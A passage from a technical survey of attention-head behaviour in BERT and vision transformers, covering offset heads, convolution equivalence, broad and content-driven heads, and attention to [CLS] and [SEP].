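With a single circle, token 8 would attend to token 1, because eight steps complete a full turn. Sinusoidal position vectors avoid this by combining fast and slow circles, so that only the right displacement matches on every circle. BERT and the ViT instead learn their position vectors, which do not have to lie on circles as long as one matrix product can bring each position's query close to its neighbour's key.

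Rotary encoding, which many newer models use, leads to the same formula. Each head rotates the query of token *i* by an angle of ω*i* and the key of token *j* by ω*j*, rather than adding a position vector to the tokens, so position affects the logit only through the difference *j* − *i*. If every query has a component that points an angle of ωδ ahead of a matching component in every key, the logit again peaks at *j* = *i* + δ. Learned biases can supply these constant components, and the angle between them sets δ.

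For images, the head needs one such term for rows and another for columns:

$$s_{ij} = a_r\cos\big(\omega\,(r_j - r_i - \delta_r)\big) + a_c\cos\big(\omega\,(c_j - c_i - \delta_c)\big)$$

The patch below has a row displacement of 1 and a column displacement of 0. Because the softmax exponentiates the sum, the weights over the grid are a product of a row part and a column part. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the row below and 90% on its own column puts 81% on the patch below. All four kinds of local head are settings of this formula:

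| Kind of head | Preferred displacement | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict local | none | high for rows and columns |
| Soft local | none | low for rows and columns |
| Axial local | none | high for one axis, low for the other |
| Offset local | one step along one axis | moderate or high |

Under this formula, a head can also fall back on [CLS] without detecting the edge of the image. Suppose the logit is 20 for the patch below, 14 for patches one step away from that target, and 17 for [CLS], regardless of which patch is attending. In the middle of the image, the patch below receives roughly 95% of the attention. The bottom row has no patch below it, so [CLS] receives the most attention, by about the same margin. Kim and colleagues show the attention weights of head 4-2 but not its logits, so the trained head may use a different arrangement.

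Position vectors allow patterns other than fixed displacements. Li and colleagues found heads in which patches on the left of a row attend to their mirror images on the right, and vice versa, so the displacement changes from patch to patch. A matrix that reflects the position vectors can produce this pattern, but rotary encoding cannot do so from position alone because it encodes only the differences between positions.

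### Offset heads as pieces of a convolution

A convolution computes a pixel's new vector from the pixels around it. It multiplies each surrounding pixel's vector by a matrix specific to that pixel's displacement, then adds the results. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that a layer of attention heads can perform this computation exactly.

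Their proof has two steps. First, suppose that each head attends entirely to one displacement and that no two heads share one. Each head then multiplies one neighbour by its own value and output matrices, and the layer adds up the heads, which is the definition of a convolution. Second, a head can attend to any chosen displacement Δ. Cordonnier and colleagues describe the displacement δ between two pixels by three numbers and give the head a vector *v* to compare with them:

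$$r_\delta = (\lVert\delta\rVert^2,\ \delta_1,\ \delta_2) \qquad v = -\alpha\,(1,\ -2\Delta_1,\ -2\Delta_2)$$

$$v \cdot r_\delta = -\alpha\lVert\delta - \Delta\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every attended pixel, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is largest for the pixel where δ equals Δ, and all the attention moves to that pixel as α grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, an α of 46 is enough for this.

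The theorem has several conditions:

- The layer needs one head for each displacement, so a 3 by 3 convolution takes nine heads.
- The position encoding has to be relative, with at least three numbers for each displacement.
- The number of output channels cannot exceed the size of a head's value vector. For heads the size of those in ViT-B/16, that means 64 channels out of 768.
- To match the convolution at the border, the image needs a margin of zeros.

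In light of the last condition, the fallback of head 4-2 can be compared to zero padding. At the edge of an image, a convolution takes in zeros from the padding, while the DeiT head takes in the value vector of [CLS].

*Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extends the theorem from pixels to patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, its formula gives nine heads for any convolution up to 33 by 33 pixels, because such a window reaches no further than the adjacent patches. For text, Cordonnier and colleagues note that the same argument gives a one-dimensional convolution as wide as the number of heads, but they did not test whether language models learn one. *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) makes a looser connection, treating every attention head in a language model as a convolution whose weights change with the input. An offset head is the special case in which the weights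 stay fixed. By Clark and colleagues' count, BERT has little that resembles a full convolutional layer. Only layer 2 has strong heads in both directions, one for the previous token and two for the next.

Cordonnier and colleagues also trained models with six layers of nine heads on small photographs, to test whether training leads attention to perform convolution, since the proof shows only that it can. When they built the three-number encoding into the model, the heads spread out into a grid around the attending pixel, and accuracy was 93.8%, the same as a standard convolutional network. This encoding forces every head to centre on some displacement, so the model could learn only which one. Models that learned their relative encoding from random starting values give stronger evidence, because some heads in the early layers still settled on single pixels at a fixed displacement, even when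 the model could also attend by content. Other heads in the same model used content or spread their attention over long distances.

### Absolute and rotary positions compared

Head 4-2 and the heads Li and colleagues describe are in models that use absolute position vectors. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (October 2026) compares four such ViTs with four that use rotary position embeddings, and finds that both kinds keep rows and columns separate, but in different ways.

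In the absolute models, the study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. About 20 of the 3,840 features encode most of the grid structure, and most of these cover a band of one or two neighbouring rows or columns. Removing the row features makes a patch's row much harder to read from its vector but hardly affects how well its column can be read. The models also depend on these features to classify images. Swapping them between patches of the same image, without changing the pixels, lowers ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. Taking them from the same patch of a different image lowers it by at most 0.7 points.

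In the rotary models, half of each head's rotations encode the row and the other half encode the column. Switching off the row rotations throughout the model reduces row predictions to chance, while column predictions stay within 7 points of normal. If the rotations are off in the first six layers and on again afterwards, the later layers recover 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure. Most of the heads that contribute most to this recovery restore mainly one axis. In one model, keeping head 6's rotations off lowers row recovery by 5.2 points and column recovery by 0.1 points.

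This supports the two-term formula, since both kinds of model contain the separate row and column signals that a patch-below head would need. The rebuilding heads attend to nearer and fewer patches than the heads that matter most for early structure, which is consistent with their being offset heads but doesn't show that they are. The study reports no attention mass at fixed displacements and concludes that its attention statistics do not explain what these heads compute. Each "head" in the experiment is a head number switched off across six layers, so it covers six separate sets of weights.

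Offset heads could explain why, in the study, a patch's absolute row and column can be predicted from the rotary models' vectors, even though rotations encode only differences between positions. These predictions are far more accurate at the border than in the interior. A vertical offset head would treat the top or bottom row differently from the others, which would make the row predictable but not the column. The accuracy at the border can't come only from a fallback to [CLS], because it was still 72 to 91% when the patches could not attend to [CLS] or other extra tokens.

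The accuracy losses are a poor measure of how much an ordinary ViT relies on any one of these heads. Removing the top rebuilding head's rotations lowers accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points when the early rotations are off, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points in the intact model.

### Are offset heads necessary?

Walmer and colleagues call offset heads "absolutely necessary" in ViTs. They argue that a ViT, unlike a convolutional network, has no built-in way to check whether one feature lies on a particular side of another. A soft local head can detect that an eye is near a nose, but not which side the eye is on, because the head treats left and right alike.

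This argument shows only the weaker claim that symmetric heads are not enough. Suppose two heads use the same value matrix. One weights the left and right neighbours equally, giving output *A*, and the other gives the left neighbour 75% and the right one 25%, giving output *B*. Then 2*B* − *A* is the left neighbour's contribution, and 3*A* − 2*B* is the right neighbour's. Neither head attends to a single offset, but the next layer can separate the two sides. Cordonnier and colleagues prove more generally that heads can express a convolution whenever their attention patterns can be combined to isolate each displacement. A network with position vectors may also have other options, since a patch's vector can carry its location along with its content.

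Offset heads appear in six models, which shows that training reliably produces them, perhaps because they are the easiest solution. This is weak evidence that the models need them, and testing that requires removing the heads.

Li and colleagues removed heads one at a time. Removing a patch-above head from the second layer strongly changed that layer's output patch vectors for nearly every image, but barely changed the model's final predictions. They attribute the small effect on predictions to a third-layer head that also attends to the patch above. The model therefore doesn't need that particular head, but it may still need at least one of the same kind. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing heads one at a time can't show whether it does.

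Kim and colleagues limited each patch to the tokens that usually receive the most attention in a given head, then trained the model further. Blocking 95% of the attention map, which left about nine tokens per patch, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Much of the attention can therefore follow fixed positions, but the experiment kept the offset targets, so it doesn't test what happens without them.

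The pruning studies of BERT also don't test offset heads directly. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed up to 40% of BERT's heads, least important first, with no noticeable loss, but did not sort them by type. *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) removed half the heads at random and lost about 2% on a set of language tasks, much as in the original BERT. If nine of 144 heads are offset heads, a random half would include all nine only about once in 670 attempts, so nearly every pruned model would still have some. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found that the most important heads tend to be in the early and middle layers. Those layers contain most of the offset heads, but also many other heads.

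Two results from other models suggest that positional heads can be necessary. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that when Voita and colleagues pruned heads from translation models, the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) removed single heads from small rotary transformers trained on an artificial task that depends on position. One head in an early layer did almost all the positional processing, and accuracy collapsed without it, while removing any other head made little difference. A model can therefore come to depend on a positional head if the task requires one and no other head duplicates it, whereas the ViT that Li and colleagues studied did have a duplicate.

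The evidence suggests that offset heads in BERT and ViTs are useful and reliably learned, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. A proper test would remove every offset head at once, compare the damage with the damage from removing the same number of other heads in the same layers, and then retrain the model to see whether new offset heads form.

### Next word and patch below

Next-word heads in BERT and patch-below heads in the ViT are the same type of head in terms of mechanism. Their attention logits peak at a fixed displacement, regardless of what the target contains. Both models learn these heads from position vectors that start without any order, and both have most of them in the first half of the network. Both kinds of head need two-way attention, because a decoder's causal mask blocks every later token.

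Heads that attend to a fixed neighbour have different uses in BERT and ViTs. A text has two directions and a grid has at least four, so a ViT needs more of these heads to cover a token's immediate surroundings. Word order also carries grammar, since a modifier often belongs to the next word. An adjacent patch has no comparable role and often shows more of the same surface. In a ViT, these heads are better suited to recording how parts are arranged, for example, that an edge continues downwards.

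BERT and DeiT also differ at the edges of the input. In DeiT, head 4-2 uses a fallback for image patches at the edge that have no neighbour in the direction it attends. In BERT, every word has a neighbour on both sides, because [CLS] precedes the first word and [SEP] follows the last. Only special tokens lack a neighbour, so DeiT's fallback has no direct counterpart in text.

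## Broad heads, and content-driven heads that look broad on average

Averaging attention maps over many inputs can make a content-driven head look broad, so the two kinds are easy to confuse in ViTs, where many published maps are averages. Clark and colleagues found BERT's broad heads by measuring entropy one input at a time, so those heads do attend broadly on individual inputs.

### Broad heads in BERT

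Most broad heads are in the lower layers, and the broadest are in the first. Broad heads typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention, so their output is close to a plain average of the value vectors. Clark and colleagues call this a bag of vectors because it keeps the contents but loses their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would give nearly the same output. A broad head can therefore give every token a rough summary of the words in the passage, but not information about which words belong together.

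The 10% figure is a loose limit. In a text of 128 tokens, it is almost 13 times the weight each token would get under uniform attention, and a head could meet it by dividing its attention equally among ten tokens, with an entropy of only 2.30 nats.

Clark and colleagues also measured the entropy of attention from [CLS] alone. In most layers it is close to the average for all tokens, but in the last layer it is 3.89 nats, which is 80% of the maximum. Attention spread equally over 49 of the 128 tokens would have the same entropy (e^3.89 ≈ 49). The figure is an average over 12 heads, so a few of them could be narrow. At most two could have an entropy near zero, because three would keep the average below 3.64 even if the other nine were uniform.

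Clark and colleagues suggest that [CLS] attends broadly in the last layer to collect information about the whole input for next-sentence prediction. This is plausible because the task uses only the [CLS] vector. The explanation could be tested on RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained without next-sentence prediction.

### Where vision transformers have their broad heads

Studies of ViTs measure average attention distance more often than entropy, so the heads they call global attend to distant patches but don't necessarily spread their attention over many of them.

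Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured attention distance in ViTs trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million images. The two lowest layers had both local and global heads, while the two highest had only global ones. When the larger models were trained only on ImageNet, their lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and accuracy was much lower. Raghu and colleagues infer that early local attention is important for accuracy. But the experiment changed the amount of data, not the attention, so too little data could have caused both effects separately.

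The number of images can't be the whole explanation either, because DeiT-Base also learned from ImageNet alone and still has the sharp patch-below head described earlier. DeiT is smaller than the models that failed to learn local attention, and its designers chose a training recipe for limited data. Local attention may therefore depend as much on how well the training suits the model as on the size of the dataset.

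In all six ViTs that Walmer and colleagues measured, the first layers have many global heads, and the average attention distance falls around layers 3 to 6. It then rises again in the label-trained, CLIP and contrastive models but stays lower in MAE and BEiT, which leads to the last-layer difference described earlier.

Walmer and colleagues note that the global start and the later dip conflict with the earlier results. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a layer with both local and global heads can have a high average distance, and Raghu and colleagues themselves found that less data leads to less local attention in the first layers. The label-trained model in the later study was trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, a small fraction of the number in JFT-300M.

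### How the training objective changes the order

The six models differ in their training images as well as their objectives. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes a cleaner comparison between two ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet, one with MoCo-v3's contrastive objective and the other with SimMIM, a masked reconstruction method that predicts raw pixels. In the later layers, the contrastive model's attention reached much further.

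In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) measured the breadth of attention, using entropy, as well as its reach. In DeiT and MoCo-v3, some early heads are sharply focused and most late heads are broad. In SimMIM, every layer has both focused and broad heads. The researchers computed the entropy of each attention distribution before averaging, so the breadth of the late heads can't come from averaging focused attention to objects in different places.

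They also varied how much of the image was masked and how large the masked squares were, and the average attention distance changed with both. This is stronger evidence that the objective affects attention distance than a comparison between separately designed methods, because the basic task stayed the same.

The direction of the effect makes sense because a contrastive model has to recognise an image as a whole, while a reconstruction model has to fill in particular places, for which nearby patches are often the best guide. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) finds the same contrast in theory, with MAE learning diverse attention patterns and contrastive learning collapsing to global ones.

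But the training objective alone doesn't determine the order. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer ViTs with DINOv3, a successor to DINO. One model had all its layers from the start, as is usual, while the others began with four and gained copies of existing layers during training. The data, number of training steps and final architecture were the same. Attention in the ordinary model was most local near layer 11 and then broadened, whereas the local phase in the grown models came at layers 3 to 6.

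The grown MAE's layers fell into repeating groups of four, with broad attention in the first layer of each group and the most local attention in the third. The ordinary MAE had no such cycle. A layer range such as "around layers 3 to 6" may therefore reflect the training procedure as well as the objective.

### Whether BEiT and MAE are closer to BERT

For ordinary tokens, BERT's broad heads are mostly in its lower layers, while those of label-trained and contrastive ViTs are mostly in the higher ones. *SemanticMIM* (2024) reports that BEiT's attention goes from global in the lower layers to local in the higher ones, and that MoCo-v3's does the opposite. In *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024), a small ViT trained with MAE has rather low attention distance and entropy in its higher layers.

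BEiT is probably a closer match to BERT than MAE is. It predicts visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as BERT predicts words, and its own later layers make the prediction. MAE predicts pixels with a separate decoder, which researchers discard after training. Walmer and colleagues think this difference strongly affects BEiT's later layers.

The resemblance has limits. BERT's middle and later heads are less broad partly because they put so much attention on [SEP], which lowers entropy without making the attention local. All six of Walmer and colleagues' models start with global attention, so only the later layers separate BEiT and MAE from the others.

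BERT's [CLS] token is more like that of an ordinary ViT than that of a reconstruction model. Next-sentence prediction trains it directly, much as labels train [CLS] in the ViT, whereas [CLS] in a reconstruction model can be just a placeholder. BERT's word tokens resemble those of a reconstruction model in layer order. Its last-layer [CLS] attends broadly, as might be expected of a token that must represent the whole input.

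### Heads that follow an object

Kim and colleagues saw head 9-1 of DeiT-Base (the second head of the tenth layer, counting from 0) follow the main object of a photograph. Some patches attended to the whole object and others to one part of it, but the head's average attention map is spread out.

One of their masks shows how much the averaging hides. For each patch, it keeps the fewest tokens that together hold 30% of the head's average attention, and it always keeps [CLS]. By the percentages they report, the mask keeps about one patch per row for the patch-below head and about 41 for head 9-1. A uniform map would need about 59 tokens, so head 9-1's average map is not far from uniform.

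Measuring one image at a time doesn't fully solve this problem in ViTs, because objects are large. If an animal covers 60 patches and a head attends to them equally, the entropy is ln 60, or 4.09 nats, which is 78% of the maximum, so the head is both broad and content-driven. In text, a verb's object is usually represented by a single word, so a BERT head that attends mainly to that word has low entropy. For a ViT head, the better test is whether its attention moves when the object moves within the image.

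Heads that pick out objects are common. Walmer and colleagues took the patches that hold 60% of the [CLS] token's attention and compared them with hand-drawn object outlines. For the best head in each layer, the overlap stopped improving around layers 3 to 6 in all six models. In the label-trained and CLIP models, the overlap then dropped sharply as attention shifted to sparse repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning. The last layers of these models are global, but many of their heads no longer pick out objects.

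Li and colleagues describe a more selective head in the last layer of their label-trained ViT. For a photograph of a macaw, the [CLS] token attended to four groups of patches that matched the blue of its wings.

Specialisation is uneven in other examples too. For a photograph of a man, *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) classes eight of the 12 heads in DINOv3's last layer as object-centred. Of the other four, two miss parts of the man and two include much of the background. The maps for these heads combine similarities between queries, keys and values, so they are not pure attention maps.

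*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) describes a picture of doughnuts in front of a box. In the original DINOv2, every head attended at least partly to the box, perhaps because part of it was visible in the centre of the picture. With additional training losses, some heads focused on individual doughnuts, and another focused on the box but not the doughnuts. Training can therefore make different heads focus on object and background, but DINOv2's standard training did not clearly do so in this example.

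### Heads that follow a relation in BERT

BERT's content-driven heads have more specific targets. The table gives results from Clark and colleagues, who label each head with its layer number followed by its head number. The baseline is the best fixed offset for the grammatical relations, and the nearest earlier mention with the same main word for coreference.

| Relation | Head | Accuracy | Baseline |
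|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object and its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner and its noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Possessive and its noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject and its verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Particle and its verb | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Coreference | 5-4 | 65% | 52% |

The particle head has the highest accuracy, but a rule that always picks the previous word does almost as well. The direct-object head is more impressive, because the distance between verb and object varies and the best fixed rule is right only 40% of the time. No single head does well across all grammatical relations. The best one finds the correct partner for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

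Clark and colleagues tested how much grammatical information the heads hold jointly by training a small classifier to find each word's grammatical parent from all the attention maps and standard word vectors. It was right for 77% of words. Accuracy fell to 30% when the maps came from a BERT with trained word and position vectors but otherwise random weights. The grammatical information in the maps therefore comes from training, not from the architecture, even though BERT's training data contains no grammatical labels.

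Coreference means that two expressions refer to the same thing, such as "the company" and "it". Head 5-4 scores close to a rule-based system, which reaches 69%. The head's advantage over matching the main word is largest for common-noun phrases, where it scores 58% compared with 40%, perhaps because it can match synonyms.

### What the two kinds of head share

BERT's direct-object head and DeiT's head 9-1 both have targets that depend on content, but their attention maps differ in structure. In the BERT head, each direct object attends to its own verb, so two direct objects in one sentence have different targets, whereas in many ViT heads every patch attends to the same object in the image.

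Park and colleagues measured this difference with mutual information, which equals the entropy of the mean row minus the mean entropy of the rows. It is 0 if every patch has the same attention map, whether that map is uniform or concentrated on one animal, and high if each patch has its own target. They normalised it and found it much lower in the later layers of MoCo-v3 than in SimMIM. Two distant patches in MoCo-v3 had almost identical attention maps, both tracing the outline of the object. SimMIM's maps depended on the attending patch, but mainly because patches attended to their surroundings and to patches that looked like them.

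Some ViT heads attend to different targets for different objects. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) examined eight ViTs for heads that can tell apart two individuals of the same category, such as two zebras. They compared pairs of patches from one zebra with pairs from two zebras, matching the two sets for displacement. Without the matching, nearness alone would distinguish the two kinds of pair with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The matching serves the same purpose as the fixed-offset baseline for BERT.

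In the strongest DINOv2 head for this test, the attention weights scored 0.795 on new images, while the best comparison of value vectors in the same model scored 0.636. The values in such heads were better at distinguishing categories than individuals. The queries and keys thus carry information about which zebra a patch belongs to, while the values carry the information that it is a zebra. Queries and keys outperformed values in all eight models, but no head stood out in the model trained with labels.

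This is the nearest counterpart to coreference in a ViT, since both tasks require linking different-looking parts or expressions to one individual. The mechanisms appear to differ, however. In BERT, a mention attends to an earlier mention. In a ViT, patches of one zebra attend to a common region of the image more reliably than they attend to each other. Sabri and colleagues call the average position of that attention an address. When they pasted two identical copies of a zebra into a scene, each had its own address. Moving one copy moved its address too, while the other's barely changed.

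A repeated word gives BERT good evidence that two mentions refer to the same thing, and matching the main word alone gets 52% right, but identical appearance gives the ViT no such evidence, so it has to tell copies apart by location. In DINOv2, Sabri and colleagues isolated a part of each query that directs attention to a region of the image regardless of its content. In 215 scenes, they replaced that part of the query for a patch on one person with the corresponding part from a patch on another person. The head's attention shifted towards the second person, while a random change of the same size left it mostly in place. Later heads still favoured the first person, so the edit changed where this head attends but not the identity that the rest of the network uses.

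None of these ViT results shows a counterpart to a grammatical relation, such as a head in which each rider's patches attend to that rider's motorcycle. The demonstrated similarities between BERT and ViTs are narrower. Both learn to select tokens by content without labels for the selection, and both have heads that connect the parts or mentions of one individual.

### Heads named after colours and shapes

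Recent work gives ViT heads names that sound as specific as BERT's, but bases them on a different kind of evidence. *DeAR* studies the last four layers of a CLIP model. It finds short text descriptions that fit each head's contribution to the image vector, groups them by meaning, and labels the head by the dominant group. Its labels include colour, shape, texture, object and location. "Location" means a place in the world, as in a photo taken in Tokyo, not a position in the image.

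These labels describe what a head adds to the image vector, not where it attends. A colour head might attend to the most colourful patches, or it might average the whole image and use its value matrix to extract the colour. In the second case it would be a broad head with a specialised output. BERT's relation heads, such as the direct-object head, are instead named for their attention weights.

The names are also less distinct than they sound. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* captions every head in the last four layers of a ViT-B/16. In one layer, four of the 12 heads have captions that refer to vibrant and varied or contrasting colours. This study and *DeAR* both use CLIP-type models of this size, though possibly with different weights. Both find that head 10 of the last layer responds to colour, but head 5 of that layer is a shape head in *DeAR* and responds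 to animal patterns and textures in the other study.

### Whether broad heads are barely trained

A dull explanation could account for many broad heads: an untrained head is already nearly uniform. Before training, the query and key matrices contain small random numbers, so all the logits are close to zero. If the logits in a row are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the entropy for *N* tokens is about

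$$H \approx \ln N - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

The entries of BERT's weight matrices are initialized with a standard deviation of about 0.02. For a token vector of 768 numbers with variance 1, each entry of a query or key then has a variance of 768 × 0.02², or about 0.31, and the scaled logits have a standard deviation of about 0.31. In a text of 128 tokens, the attention entropy is about 4.80 nats out of a possible 4.85, and the largest attention weight is below 2%.

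The last-layer attention from [CLS] is not in this state, since 3.89 nats is almost 1 nat below the maximum. The heads in BERT's first layer are harder to judge, because the limit of 10% covers both heads that give some words close to 10%, and so have moved far from their starting point, and heads that have hardly moved.

A near-uniform head can still be useful. Its value and output matrices can learn even if its queries and keys do not, and it can supply an average of the sentence without selective attention. Researchers have tested whether such heads are useful by removing them, with mixed results.

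The results that favour the explanation that broad attention is the default come mainly from ViTs. Raghu and colleagues' large models failed to develop local heads when they had too little training data. Li and colleagues found a first-layer head whose patches spread their attention over all distances. It is one of the most important heads in the model, but its importance comes from [CLS] attending to itself, and the broad attention between patches contributed little.

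Xie and colleagues removed the last layers of a label-trained model before adapting it to new tasks. With two to eight layers removed, the model estimated human poses better than the full model and estimated depth about as well. A model trained by masked reconstruction did not benefit. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the label-trained model's last heads, which attend to nearly the same tokens as one another. The evidence is indirect, because removing a layer also removes its feed-forward network, and late layers trained for classification might not help with pose estimation regardless of what their heads do.

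Other results suggest that broad heads can be useful. Park and colleagues found that attention in the last layer of MoCo-v3 is nearly the same for every patch, so it moves all the patches of an image by nearly the same vector. This makes the patches no easier to tell apart, but the vector differs between images and pushes their representations apart, which helps a simple classifier separate the images.

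Heads with diffuse attention can also reduce accuracy, so they are not all inert. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* identifies "interfering" heads that spread their attention over trees, grass and other background. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with deliberately misleading backgrounds, removing these heads raised average accuracy from 76.6% to 83.3%, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 47.0% to 60.1%. Removing random heads left the average almost unchanged. The same heads might help on ordinary photographs, where the background is often a useful clue.

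There is less evidence from text. The BERT pruning studies described earlier removed heads by importance or at random, not by entropy. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test, using models that fill in masked words with attention in both directions. Removing the quarter of heads with the longest average reach in each block hurt performance much more than removing the quarter with the shortest, especially when the relevant evidence was far from the masked word. But the ranking uses distance, so it mixes broad heads with heads that focus on one distant word. It is similarly unclear which heads the rankings select in studies that prune global heads in speech models.

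The dull explanation is unlikely for late heads in contrastive ViTs and for BERT's last-layer [CLS] attention, but it remains possible for the broad heads in BERT's first layer. A two-step experiment could settle this. The first step would replace each head's attention weights with equal weights and leave its value vectors unchanged. If BERT's predictions stayed the same, the queries and keys would be contributing nothing. The second step would remove the head to test whether the average itself is useful.

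## Attention to [CLS] and [SEP] in BERT

Clark and colleagues found that BERT gives over half of its attention in layers 6 to 10 to the two [SEP] tokens. This is more than 32 times what they would receive if attention were spread evenly across all tokens.

Heads in BERT's early layers attend most to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the late layers to full stops and commas. Many heads put more than half of their attention on these tokens. The uncased version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, has a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) reports the same shift from the start token to the end token in BERT and in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder.

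Clark and colleagues suggest that these tokens stand out because they are always available. Every input contains [CLS] and [SEP], and training never masks them. Full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data after "the". Availability can't be the whole explanation, though, because "the" is not among the sinks they report.

### The case for a no-op

Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] puts more than 90% of its attention on itself and the other [SEP]. It is therefore unlikely to summarise its segment for other tokens to read, since a token doing that should attend broadly over the segment. [SEP] could still do so if it picked up content in the first few layers and carried it forward in its residual stream.

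Head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, suggests that [SEP] can also serve as a fallback. Words that are not nouns have no such verb, and in this head most of them attend to [SEP]. The head would behave this way if every word had a moderate logit for [SEP] and each direct object had a higher logit for its verb. The same kind of arrangement could make DeiT's patch-below head fall back on [CLS].

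Clark and colleagues therefore propose that a head attends to [SEP] as a no-op when its function doesn't apply. The evidence from head 8-10 comes from inspecting examples and shows only where the attention goes. The attention map would look the same if [SEP] had a value vector of ordinary size and so gave every word attending to it a similar update.

Clark and colleagues also measured how BERT's loss on masked words responds to each attention weight. The gradient for attention to [SEP] becomes very small from layer 5, the same layer where attention to [SEP] becomes high. Slightly more or less attention to [SEP] therefore hardly changes BERT's predictions. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the head's result for token *i*, the gradient for a single attention weight is

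$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weight on [SEP] is close to zero if [SEP]'s value vector is tiny, as the no-op account predicts. It is also close to zero if the value vector is long but points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, or if the loss barely depends on the head.

The gradient describes only very small changes and treats each attention weight as if it could change alone. Suppose a word gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP], whose value vector is zero, and 0.1 to other words that all have the same value vector of length 1. The head's output has length 0.1, and the gradient for [SEP] is exactly zero. Deleting [SEP] would shift its 0.9 to the other words and make the output ten times as long. The no-op account therefore predicts a tiny gradient but allows for a large effect from removing [SEP].

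An experiment by Kovaleva and colleagues comes close to testing this. In fine-tuned copies of BERT, they replaced a head's attention weights with equal weights for every token. A head that had been attending to [SEP] would then add an average of the whole input to every token. Changing some heads this way raised scores, by up to 1.2 percentage points on the paraphrase task MRPC. Changing all 12 heads of the first layer raised the score by 3.2 points on RTE, a logical inference task, and lowered scores by at most 0.2 points on two larger tasks.

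BERT apparently tolerates unwanted updates from one layer at a time. RTE is the smallest of the seven datasets, so the gain there may be partly noise. Kovaleva and colleagues also didn't select heads by type or flatten several layers at once, which would be a harder test of whether BERT needs a no-op.

### How much [SEP] contributes

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the size of what each token contributes. They wrote a head's output for token *i* as a sum of transformed vectors:

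$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j*, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ maps the value vector back to 768 numbers. The size of token *j*'s contribution is the norm (length) of its term in the sum, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

Suppose a word gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.1 to a verb, and the transformed vectors of [SEP] and the verb have lengths of 0.1 and 1. [SEP] then contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the verb contributes one of length 0.1. From the attention map, the head would appear to draw almost entirely on [SEP], although the verb contributes slightly more.

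Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to 992 Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' data. The attention weights showed the familiar concentration on [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation, but the contributions of these tokens were generally small. Attention and the length of the transformed vector tended to offset each other, most strongly for [SEP]:

| Attended token | Rank correlation between attention and length |
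|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

[SEP]'s short vectors fit the no-op account better than the alternative explanation that BERT shrinks the vectors of all common tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues did find a rank correlation of 0.75 between a token's frequency rank and the length of its transformed vector, so rarer tokens tend to have longer vectors, and [SEP] is around the 28th most common of some 30,000 tokens. But frequency alone would not explain why [SEP]'s vector is shortest where it receives the most attention.

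The heads' matrices appear to cause most of the shrinking. The standard deviation of the vectors' lengths is 12% of the mean before a head transforms them and 22% afterward.

[SEP] can still contribute to a head's output when its transformed vector is short. In the head with the greatest relative variation in vector length, the lengths range from 0.96 to 12.66. If [SEP] had the shortest vector and received 0.9 of the attention, and a verb had the longest and received the other 0.1, their weighted lengths would be 0.86 and 1.27. [SEP] would then account for about 40% of the combined length. This head is in layer 2, before [SEP] becomes the main target of attention, so later heads may shrink [SEP] more.

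These lengths also affect the earlier arguments. If text tokens have much longer transformed vectors than [SEP], the 10% of [SEP]'s attention that goes to other tokens could contribute as much as the 90% that goes to the two [SEP]s, so [SEP] may collect more content than its attention suggests. The gradient result also partly depends on the length result, because a short value vector by itself makes the gradient small. Kobayashi and colleagues object that gradient methods ignore the size of the input. This objection applies to gradients with respect to token vectors, such as those of Pascual and colleagues, but not to Clark and colleagues' gradients with respect to attention weights.

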